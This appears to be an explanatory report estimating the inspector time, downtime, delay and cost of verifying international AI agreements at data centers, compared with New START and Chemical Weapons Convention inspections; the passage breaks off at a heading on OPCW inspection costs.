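# The burden and cost of inspecting AI data centers: inspector time, disruption to operators, delay and money

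## What makes AI verification a burden, and how can the burden be measured?

AI verification means checking whether a state or company is following agreed rules on developing or using artificial intelligence. Most proposals for international rules focus on hardware, because training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialized chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of power. Much of the checking would therefore happen inside data centers. Inspectors would have to travel there, the owners would have to let them in, and the computers might have to slow down or stop during inspections. There is almost no experience with AI verification, so its burdens can only be estimated, but arms control has decades of experience with similar burdens from the New START nuclear treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency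 (IAEA).

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of servers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. The servers hold accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computation; Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. AMD's *Reference Cluster Design Architecture* (2025) puts 1,024 accelerators in 128 servers, or eight per server. Cables connect the servers into a cluster, which is used mainly for training and inference. Training produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers using a huge amount of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

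During training, thousands of accelerators share one calculation, constantly swapping intermediate results and waiting for one another. Stephen Douglas of the network-testing company Spirent warns in RCR Wireless' *How AI workloads are changing the rules of testing in data centers* (2026) that even minor losses of traffic can disrupt this synchronization and make the whole run less accurate. CircleID's *NANOG 97 Explores the Networking Challenges Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that a protocol commonly used in large clusters cannot tolerate lost or reordered data. So an inspector who unplugs a few cables may interrupt far more than the servers connected to them.

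The rest of the calculations use a hypothetical data center, called the example site. It has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers of eight, and it cost $5 billion to build. One accelerator available for one hour (an accelerator-hour) is worth $2.50. These assumed figures are round so that the arithmetic is easy to redo. At that rate, an hour of the whole site is worth $250,000, a day $6 million and a year about $2.19 billion. Those sums assume every accelerator is always busy, so they overstate the value for any real operator.

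*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The example site would hold about half a percent of them and draw roughly 100 megawatts, based on the paper's rate of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

### What an agreement might limit, and what inspectors would check

The most commonly proposed limit is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run needs permission or is prohibited. The European Union's AI Act already has a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, above which a model's provider has extra duties. If each accelerator at the example site sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (again an assumption), the site would pass that threshold in about 69 hours.

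Other rules would concern the kind of work a cluster does. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, lists some claims a host might have to prove: that a cluster is running inference and no training, that the model it serves has passed certain tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data. "Host" here means both the state where the data center stands and its operator.

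Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures from the companies themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them.

Inspectors at a declared data center would want to check that the declared chips are present, that nobody has tampered with the chips or the monitoring equipment, and that the chips are doing the declared work. People can count chips. Tampering is harder to find, since it may mean opening servers and tracing cables. A visitor can see almost nothing of the work itself, because a server training a forbidden model looks and sounds like one doing something permitted. Most of the technical proposals are meant to make that work possible to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a further task, the search for data centers that nobody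 has declared. That search relies heavily on satellites, intelligence services and whistleblowers, and puts little burden on declared sites.

### The methods in outline

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. On-site inspectors appear in seven of them, tamper-proof cameras in five, cryptographic proof of training in four and the rerunning of declared work in three. Inspectors are probably the most common partly because they already exist.

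In a counting visit, inspectors walk the halls and compare the chips they find with the host's declaration. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start such visits immediately if given access. Ansari likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive. Inspectors can learn from a count what was in the building that day, but very little about what the chips were computing.

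Cameras and seals keep the count valid between inspections. Cameras record the doors and server rows while inspectors are away, and a broken seal on a cabinet shows that someone has opened it. Inspectors then need to return only to service this equipment, investigate an alarm, or supervise a repair that requires breaking a seal.

A network tap copies the traffic that passes over a data center's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a tap between the cluster and the outside world to turn the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original. The inspectorate (the body that sends the inspectors) receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Later the inspectorate picks some hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data inside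 a secure facility, where machines check it without showing it to the inspectors.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectorate checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance however much traffic the site produces, so a bigger data center needs more storage but no more samples. The design depends on physical monitoring to rule out a second, untapped cable, and it targets the smuggling out of results more than the secret computation itself. The goal is a device that operators could retrofit to sites of about 100,000 accelerators with as little added delay as possible. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* points out that a tap could also go inside the cluster, but there it would have to handle training traffic, which does not tolerate data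 loss.

Recomputation reruns a sample of the declared work on trusted machines. If the results match, the declaration was true for that sample. Scher and Thiergart describe how the samples help the host account for its chip-hours until too few remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. The example site would have 876 million chip-hours a year to account for. Both sides must trust the machines used for the rerun, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve, and the host may have to run its own software in a way that gives repeatable results.

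On-chip attestation moves part of the checking into the accelerator. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of its identity, configuration or loaded software. It can also help show its location, because the time it takes to answer distant servers limits how far from them it can be. Anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's answers. Counting operations on the chip securely enough for a treaty is further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then another 4 years before enough chips have the feature.

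A cryptographic proof is mathematical evidence, supplied by the host, that a stated computation produced a stated result. The inspectorate can check it without seeing the model or the data, so in principle the host reveals less than with any other method. But generating the proof takes extra computing, and Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms in his survey.

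These methods can partly substitute for one another. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Such access takes more inspector time and requires more openness than a device might one day need for the same job. A claim that a scheme needs few inspectors is therefore incomplete without an account of what the scheme needs instead.

### Five measures

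No single number can describe all of this. Five measures cover most of what hosts and inspectorates are likely to argue about.

| Measure | Unit | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days | One inspector at a facility for one day of up to eight hours | Time on site only; travel and office analysis go under cost |
| Downtime and compute overhead | Accelerator-hours lost; for overhead, also a percentage of the site's computing | Downtime is time when accelerators cannot do the host's work because of verification; overhead is the continuing share that verification consumes or slows |
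| Interference with commercial operations | Events per year, each with its length in hours or days | Late deliveries, postponed upgrades, customers' jobs moved out of sight, areas or records that staff had to open |
| Time to result | Days | From the decision to check something to a finding on which the parties can act |
| Total regime cost | Dollars per year | Everything the inspectorate and the hosts spend or lose, with a yearly share of equipment and development |

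Interference is harder to measure than the other burdens. Waiting three days for an inspector to approve an upgrade may annoy an operator more than an afternoon's downtime, even if no accelerator-hours are lost. Converting such events to dollars would hide most of what matters about them, so it seems better to count and describe them.

Two inspections can look the same in the inspectorate's records even if one costs the host a hundred times as much as the other. Suppose two inspectors spend one day at the example site, which makes two inspector-days. They ask to open 125 servers, one percent of the total, and the work takes four hours. If the host can route its work around those servers, it loses 4,000 accelerator-hours, worth $10,000. If the servers belong to a training run that spans the whole site and has to pause, the host loses 400,000 accelerator-hours, worth $1 million.

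A permanent camera could run for all 8,760 hours of the year with little inspector time. If one inspector came for a day each quarter to service it, it would use four inspector-days a year and perhaps no accelerator time. A monitoring device that slowed the cluster by one percent would not disturb the staff, but over a year it would use up as much computing as a complete stop of more than three and a half days.

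Time to result should be recorded separately from inspector time because results can arrive long after inspectors leave. Inspectors may spend one day collecting samples that a trusted cluster then takes weeks to rerun. If a site could exceed the EU's compute threshold in under three days, a finding that arrives after a month can support a penalty but cannot stop the training run.

Adding the five measures together would count some burdens twice, because lost accelerator-hours appear in the second measure as a physical quantity and again in total regime cost, at $2.50 each. The physical figure is also more stable, since halving the price of computing would halve the dollar loss but leave the number of lost accelerator-hours unchanged.

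### What the host must permit, and what somebody pays

Complaints about inspections tend to treat intrusiveness and expense as one thing. Intrusiveness is what the host must permit, such as strangers in the building, cameras in the halls, copies of its traffic, and limits on when it may change its equipment, while expense is what somebody pays. A camera is cheap but fairly intrusive, whereas a cryptographic proof could be very expensive and reveal almost nothing. The tap of Cankaya and colleagues falls in between, since the inspectorate sees only hashes but the host must store the data behind them for as long as the agreement requires.

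Spending more can make inspections somewhat less intrusive, for instance by paying for a secure facility where only machines examine the host's data. Managed access, an older method, lets inspectors see what they need while the host shields unrelated sensitive things. Neither method eliminates intrusion. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. An operator might worry most about its models and its customers' data, while its government might worry most about military work on the same machines.

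The inspectorate would normally pay its inspectors' wages and travel. The operator would bear the hours its staff spend escorting visitors and, unless the agreement provides for compensation, the lost computing. In the four-hour pause above, the operator's $1 million loss would far exceed any plausible bill for two inspectors' time. An inspectorate's budget is therefore a poor guide to a regime's total cost. The budget could even shrink while the total grew, if the agreement replaced visits with devices that slow the operator's computers.

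Some verification costs are paid once and others every year. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. This small one-time cost does not include producing the device in quantity or the host's ongoing storage. To compare the two, one can spread a one-time cost over the equipment's useful life, so that $50 million of installed monitoring that lasts five years counts as $10 million a year. Early research may lower the recurring costs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, argues that near-term research and development can reduce both the costs and the security concerns of later agreements.

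### What existed by early December 2026

As of 2026, no publicly known agreement had put foreign inspectors inside an AI data center to check what its chips were doing. AI verification was still at the stage of prototypes and workshops. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended one such workshop in May, hosted by the research organization FAR.AI with the Center for AI Safety.

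Amodo was building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing said it was running a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team (people who try to defeat the system) controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. That is the right sort of test, but a few racks hold far fewer than 12,500 servers, and Amodo's post gives no figures for inspector time, slowdown or cost.

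The nearest thing to checking at scale came from export control. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool helps to establish where the company's chips are. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about as many as one example site holds, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A program on each server reads operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the two newest chip generations add cryptographic attestation (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). The tool was voluntary for most customers until late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI computing to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To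 Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no starting date. The US Congress was meanwhile considering a Chip Security Act that would make location tracking compulsory for exported chips (Mondaq, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, 2026).

This suggests that location checks on chips can be widely adopted without operators having to stop their clusters. It is little evidence that the tool could verify a treaty. The tool helps locate a chip but doesn't show what the chip is computing, and the company that runs it answers to one government, so a rival state is unlikely to accept it as neutral.

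Company auditing was also advancing in the United States, where leading AI companies made a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those auditors would examine how models behave, and the milestones give other countries no right to inspect.

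If governments agreed to pause training today, they would have few tools for telling permitted work from forbidden work. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise, concludes that such a treaty would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat powering off as the fallback wherever verification cannot give assurance. How heavy the burden of verification looks therefore depends on the alternative. An operator will compare it with running freely and count every lost hour as a cost, but governments that have already decided on limits may have to compare it with a shutdown. At the example site, a shutdown would forgo $6 million of computing a day, while verification that used a tenth of the site's capacity would forgo $600,000.

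## What did New START's inspection quotas demand of each side?

The New START treaty limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and let each country inspect the other's bases. It entered into force on February 5, 2011 and expired fifteen years later. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers, and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty is a useful precedent for AI verification because two rival governments opened some of their most secret facilities to each other, after agreeing in detail on how much disruption the visits could cause.

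The 18 inspections came in two kinds. Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons, mainly missiles in their launchers. Type Two inspections covered places with only non-deployed weapons, such as missiles in storage or under repair, and also checked weapons that a country claimed to have scrapped or converted.

| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly quota for each side | 10 | 8 |
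| Where | Bases for land-based missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers | Storage, repair, loading and training facilities, test ranges, scrapping sites, former weapons sites |
| What inspectors checked | Declared numbers of missiles, launchers and bombers; the warheads on one missile or the nuclear weapons on up to three bombers | Declared numbers and types of non-deployed weapons; whether scrapped or converted weapons were really out of use |
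| Time limit | Missile and submarine bases: as long as the warhead count took, plus up to 24 hours. Air bases: 30 hours | 24 hours, or 12 hours for most checks on scrapped or converted weapons |
| Repeat visits in a year | Only two facilities could receive a second visit | At most two visits to the same facility |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the host first told inspectors how many warheads sat on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check instead of counting every warhead. If one missile in twenty carried undeclared warheads, ten random checks in a year would have a 40% chance of finding at least one such missile. That chance is low for an audit, but it might still worry a government planning to cheat.

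### One inspection, from notice to report

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate, describes what would happen if US inspectors wanted to visit a Russian base with missiles in underground silos.

The United States had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed at one of two agreed points of entry. In that notice, it did not have to name the base it would inspect. The team could have up to ten members, all from a list of at most 300 inspectors that Russia had already reviewed. Russian escorts met the team on arrival and could examine its equipment for hidden functions.

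Within four hours of landing, the inspection team's leader named the base in writing. Russia then had one hour to restrict movement and work there. Missiles, mobile launchers, and any container or closed vehicle big enough to hide one could not leave the base. Crews could not open silo doors or begin installing or removing missiles or warheads. Similar rules applied at submarine and bomber bases. Missile submarines had to stay close to shore and out of dry dock, and bombers could not leave their base or start taking on weapons. Emergency work was exempt.

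Russia also had to report how many of the base's missiles were there. If fewer than half were present, the team could choose another site or go home without using up an inspection. Otherwise Russia had to get the inspectors to the base within 24 hours of the team naming it.

When the inspectors arrived, the hosts had one hour to give a safety briefing and hand over a site diagram and the warhead figures. The inspection team leader then chose one deployed missile and, if the base had declared any, one empty silo. The freeze then ended for the launchers and missiles the leader had not chosen, but anything large enough to hold a missile still had to stay on site until the inspectors checked or released it.

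At the silo, the inspectors confirmed the location with a satellite receiver and watched from within about 50 meters as the crew opened the door. The crew could remove the missile's front section and cover each warhead out of sight. The inspectors then counted the covered warheads without seeing their design, which is managed access in its simplest form. If the hosts said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could have it tested with a neutron detector.

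Part of the team could meanwhile check the base's maintenance facility and read the missiles' serial numbers. If they did this afterwards, they had up to 24 hours. Only the hosts could use cameras. If a question about an object or building remained unresolved, the hosts had to photograph it on request and attach the picture to the inspection report, which both sides kept. The team had to leave the country within 24 hours of returning to the point of entry, unless it was inspecting another site next.

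The base therefore had at most a day's warning, even if the government in Moscow had more. The freeze also lasted about a day if Russia used all the time it had to transport the team, so Russia could shorten the disruption by getting the inspectors there faster. Inspectors could interfere with the base's work only as far as the agreed procedures required, and a country could temporarily exempt a facility in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster or an ongoing military operation.

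The visiting country flew its inspectors in on its own aircraft or on commercial flights, and paid for the services its aircraft needed at the point of entry. The host supplied escorts and paid for meals, lodging, work space, transport inside the country and urgent medical care. Inspectors could speak to base staff only through the escorts and could split into groups as small as two, so a full team might keep five or more escorts busy at once. Each country hosted about as often as it visited, so these expenses roughly evened out.

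### How many inspector-days a year?

The treaty set no overall limit on inspector time, and we cannot calculate a maximum from its terms because the warhead count had no deadline. Any estimate has to assume how long the count took.

Ten inspectors working for 24 hours make 240 inspector-hours, or 30 inspector-days of eight hours. Eight Type Two inspections at that length come to 240 inspector-days. Ten Type One inspections at missile or submarine bases come to 300, before the warhead counts. Each hour of counting adds 100 inspector-hours over the ten inspections, or 12.5 inspector-days. If each count took *h* hours and the rest of the inspection followed it, the yearly ceiling was

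540 + 12.5*h* inspector-days.

At 24 hours for each count, the ceiling is 840 hours. The two sides could agree to extend most inspections by eight hours, which would raise the total to at most 1,020 hours.

These figures assume that all ten people worked around the clock. If each worked one eight-hour shift in every 24 hours, the total would fall from 840 inspector-days to 280, with 20 for each Type One inspection and ten for each Type Two. A country would probably plan for something closer to the lower figure. That figure still excludes travel and waiting, which could easily take longer than the inspection itself. A team might spend over three days in Russia for a single 24-hour inspection.

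Each side used its full quota of 18 inspections in 2011, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). For the second treaty year, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012) lists 14 inspections by the United States (nine Type One and five Type Two) and 12 by Russia (seven Type One and five Type Two). These counts cover only the period to October 18, 2012, about 70% of the way through the treaty year, when the United States had used 78% of its quota and Russia 67%. On the shift assumption above, the U.S. inspections took about 230 inspector-days and the Russian inspections about 190.

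The two governments also seem to have matched each other's visits. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare one about a day later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The number of inspections in a given month may therefore reflect diplomacy as much as what either side needed to check.

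### Were 18 inspections really worth 28?

The START I treaty, signed in 1991, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. An earlier Congressional Research Service report on arms control monitoring breaks these down into ten warhead inspections, fifteen inspections of declared numbers or suspect sites, and three of former facilities. Supporters of New START argued that the drop to 18 lost nothing important. Under New START, one Type One visit covered both warheads and declared numbers, so counting each of the ten Type One visits twice and adding the eight Type Two visits gives 28.

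The second part of the argument was that Russia had fewer places to inspect. The Congressional Research Service report gives 60 facilities under START I and 34 under New START. If every visit went to a different facility, inspectors could reach 47% of them in a year under the old treaty and 53% under the new one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) counts about 70 facilities under START I, including former Soviet sites outside Russia, and 35 under New START. With those counts, coverage rises from 40% to 51%.

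The argument holds up fairly well for declared bases, but START I also had inspections that did not count toward the 28. These took place after mobile missiles returned from exercises, when a facility closed, and whenever a country scrapped or converted weapons. New START dropped the post-exercise inspections and counted visits to check scrapped weapons toward the Type Two quota. The permanent US monitoring post outside the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk had closed in December 2009, as START I expired, and Russia rejected US efforts to restore it under the new treaty. Instead, Russia had to announce each new solid-fuel missile 48 hours before it left the factory, so that US satellites could look for it.

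Combining two inspections also means fewer surprise visits. If a country moves an extra missile onto a base for a month, any visit in that month could expose it, and ten visits that each check two things give inspectors fewer chances to catch it than twenty visits that each check one.

However, the United States needed less reassurance than it had in 1991. It had counted Russian missiles for fifteen years, and Russia was adding six or seven mobile missiles a year where the Soviet Union had produced dozens. The new inspections also revealed more, because inspectors checked the actual number of warheads on a missile, while START I inspectors could confirm only that it carried no more than the maximum for its type. The claim that 18 New START inspections equaled 28 under START I therefore seems reasonable for information on declared bases, but too generous for everything START I inspectors did.

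The reduction in burden was more straightforward for the hosts, who faced 18 short-notice freezes a year instead of 28 and had no foreign monitors living near a factory. Inspector-days can be a poor measure of what inspectors learn. For example, one US inspector at the Votkinsk post, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

### What did it cost?

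There is little evidence on what the inspections cost. The treaty's preamble made a cheaper verification system one of its aims, and the Congressional Research Service judged New START's monitoring less costly and complex than START I's. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress that the new inspections would significantly reduce the burden on the people who operate US nuclear forces. These statements suggest a reduction in cost and burden, but they do not show how much either government saved.

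In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for the US Congress, estimated what several pending arms treaties would cost the United States. The estimates are useful as history, but they were made before START I inspectors had visited any bases, and they should not be used as the cost of a later, simpler system such as New START.

Even a complete US inspection budget would leave out some of the burden of inspections. If a freeze makes a missile crew postpone maintenance for a day, probably nobody charges the treaty office for the delay.

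### Three inspections or seven?

Negotiators had argued over inspection quotas long before New START. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hard part because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site. By 1963 the United States wanted seven such inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty the three countries signed that year left underground tests legal, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on this number, according to the Congressional Research Service.

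The gap between three and seven visits did matter technically. If one in ten suspicious tremors was really a secret test, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random, three visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, seven a 52% chance, and ten a 65% chance. More visits would always improve the odds, so choosing a number meant making political decisions about how much risk of cheating was acceptable and how many foreign visits a suspicious government could tolerate.

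Much the same is true of New START's quota of 18 inspections a year. Calculations can show what a government gives up by accepting fewer inspections, and they may narrow the range of quotas that both sides can defend, but they are unlikely to settle the final number.

### How the inspections ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The two countries still extended the treaty for five years in 2021. When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia turned the American team back, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Russia said its inspectors were having trouble getting visas and other documents because of sanctions over Ukraine. The United States replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections, according to the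 Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he promised to respect the limits on weapons. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in response. The US government called the suspension legally invalid, but inspectors still could not get in.

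According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States had high confidence, even without inspections, that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but it could not certify that Russia had complied. Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times. Renewed inspections would have reduced the doubt but not removed it. Satellites and other intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation, so inspections were especially valuable for detecting small ones.

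New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump never formally responded, according to NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August.

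Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Even if that account is accurate, agreeing that nuclear risks should be reduced gives nobody the right to inspect a base.

### What carries over to data centers

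A cap on inspections would help data center operators as it helped missile bases. Suppose an AI agreement allowed at most two inspections of any site per year, and each paused the whole example site described earlier for four hours. The operator would know before the year began that it could lose up to 800,000 accelerator-hours, worth $2 million. It could leave slack in its training schedule and perhaps write the possible delay into customers' contracts. The cap would not protect the inspectorate in the same way, because a quota like New START's limits how often inspectors can come but cannot make a host admit them.

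The freeze would partly carry over to data centers. Operators could keep chips and servers from leaving a building for a day while the installed ones kept computing, though this would delay some repairs and deliveries. The freeze would preserve the evidence needed to count chips, but it would do much less to preserve evidence of what they had been computing. Moving a missile takes time and heavy vehicles, which satellites may see, but an operator with a day's warning could stop a forbidden training run and delete its files. Short-notice visits would therefore need to be backed by records that the operator cannot secretly change, such as the hashes from a network tap.

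The number of visits data centers would need has to be calculated separately from New START's quota of 18 inspections. The treaty covered about 35 Russian facilities, and the government that signed it was responsible for all of them. That government had no customers to compensate when an inspection delayed work at a missile base, and its own inspectors could visit American bases in return.

New START's rule that the host pays was simple because the host was one government. Most large data centers belong to companies, so an AI agreement would have to specify whether the state or the firm pays. An operator could lose a day's work to foreign inspectors and gain nothing directly when its government inspected a competitor abroad.

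## What do chemical plants bear under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it for its 193 member states. Some chemicals used to make these weapons also have large civilian markets, so OPCW inspectors visit ordinary factories to check that nobody is making or diverting chemicals for weapons.

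Chemical plant inspections are the closest precedent for inspecting AI data centers because OPCW inspectors visit companies with customers, competitors and trade secrets, whereas New START inspectors visited military bases owned by the governments that had signed the treaty. Companies are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so governments had to pass laws to make them cooperate. In Britain, a firm that denies inspectors sufficient access can face prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. In India, it is an offence to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection, according to *Verification*, a guide by NACWC, the Indian office that implements the convention. More than 80 states have chemical plants subject to these inspections, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW reaches three thousand industry inspections milestone*.

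### Four classes of plant

The convention sorts declared sites by how dangerous their chemicals are and how much those chemicals are used commercially. The rules in the table come from the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms. The last column shows how many sites the OPCW (2023) planned to inspect in 2024.

| Class | What the site handles | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Sites to inspect in 2024 |
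|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals made or used as weapons, such as nerve agents, with few peaceful uses | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | No limit | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use that could serve in weapons; thresholds run from 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 96 hours | 49 of 227 (22%) |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that have been weapons but that industry uses in bulk; over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours | 10 of 361 (2.8%) |
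| Other chemical production facilities | Other organic chemicals, over 200 tonnes a year, on equipment that could also make toxic ones | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours | 130 of 4,367 (3.0%) |

Inspectors can take up to another 24 hours on site to write their report, and both sides can agree to extend the inspection.

The OPCW decides how often to return to a site, using software that accounts for the site's risk and the time since the last visit. In Britain, it has inspected Schedule 1 sites every two or three years and Schedule 2 sites every three or four. At the 2024 rate, a plant in the last of the convention's four classes would wait an average of 34 years between inspections. Across all four classes, the OPCW planned to visit 200 of 4,983 sites that year, or 4%.

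The convention also allows inspections of undeclared sites. Any member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, with 12 hours' notice and up to 84 hours on site. According to the British guide, no state has ever requested one. All practical experience of inspections under the convention therefore comes from declared sites.

### One inspection, from phone call to final report

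When the OPCW decides to inspect a British plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical, it notifies the UK National Authority, an office in the energy ministry, which immediately phones the company. The company then has about two days to find the managers who know the declared equipment, gather three years of records and set aside a lockable room for the inspectors. The ministry also asks the company to provide lunch, because inspectors finish sooner if they stay on site.

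An inspection team usually has two to four inspectors. In Britain, two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down meet the inspectors at the airport, check their passports and equipment, and must get them to the plant within 12 hours of landing. In India, escorts go to the plant ahead of the inspectors to help staff prepare.

The inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant, because companies do not declare their manufacturing processes. A company representative briefs them on the site's history, layout, products and safety rules. The convention allows three hours for this, though one is usually enough. The inspectors may then take a short tour before proposing an inspection plan, which the company and the escorts can discuss. Visits can be scheduled around staff, so if a plant manager is free only on Thursday, the inspectors can see that manager's building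 then.

During the physical inspection, staff take the inspectors through production areas, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment, and sometimes through disused buildings and the first aid room. Managers answer questions about their own areas. The inspectors do not operate any equipment, but they may ask to watch employees take a sample or count stock. The convention allows them to work around the clock, but they try to keep to the plant's normal hours. The guide does not ask companies to stop production, so the plant can presumably keep running. The inspection mainly takes up the time of the people who manage the plant.

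The inspectors then check the plant's records against its stock. They add the opening stock of a chemical to everything the plant made or bought, subtract what it used, sold, lost or sent away as waste, and compare the result with what is left. If a plant began the year with 5 tonnes, made 40, used 10, sold 30 and lost 1, it should have 4 tonnes left. If the tank holds only 2, the other 2 tonnes need explaining. At Schedule 1 and 2 sites, the check covers the previous three calendar years and the current year to date. At other sites, it covers the previous year and the current one.

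Sampling is rare. The OPCW planned at most six inspections with sampling over 2024 and 2025. Plant staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch, and two extra inspectors usually join the team to do the analysis. The analysis requires about 20 square meters of laboratory space, and the instruments may have to run overnight.

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the inspectors write a report of preliminary findings. The company sees the draft and can correct errors and point out business secrets before anyone signs it. The escorts check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and aren't taking any documents without the company's consent. A final report usually follows within two weeks. If nobody has comments or unresolved issues, it reaches the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the end of the inspection.

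Most problems are small, such as a wrong address or an outdated product code, and the company fixes them in its next declaration. A serious omission becomes an "issue requiring further attention", and the company must correct and resubmit its declaration. The worst result is an "uncertainty", which means missing records or overly limited access prevented the inspectors from confirming that the site was clean. Uncertainties are very rare, but they suggest to every other member state that the host country may be breaking the convention.

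### How many inspections does the OPCW carry out?

The OPCW usually carried out 241 inspections a year, and its budget documents confirm that number for 2018 and 2019. The pandemic cut it to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. For 2022, one of these budgets gives both 180 and 160. It also says that the OPCW failed to carry out 20 planned inspections that year, so the OPCW probably planned 180 and carried out 160.

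Member states approved 200 inspections a year for 2024 and 2025. The OPCW cited the rising cost of flights, interpreters and ground transport among its constraints. Member states called the cut temporary and expected to return to 241 inspections in 2026, but the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for that year and postponed the return to 241 until 2027.

India objected to the delay. Its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), a statement to the other members, argued that 241 inspections was a return to normal and that the OPCW should look for savings in administration instead. India received 25 of the 241 inspections in 2019, so it was asking for more inspections even though its own factories are often inspected. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) also welcomed the planned return to 241. These statements are some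 evidence that the burden is tolerable, although they came from governments and plant managers might have felt differently.

By the end of the year, late payments by member states had put even the lower number for 2026 in doubt. On November 23 the director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that about €20 million in contributions, a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. She had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from December 1, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Delegates were also due to consider changes to the 2027 budget that week, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), so the figure of 241 was not yet certain either.

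### What one inspection costs the OPCW

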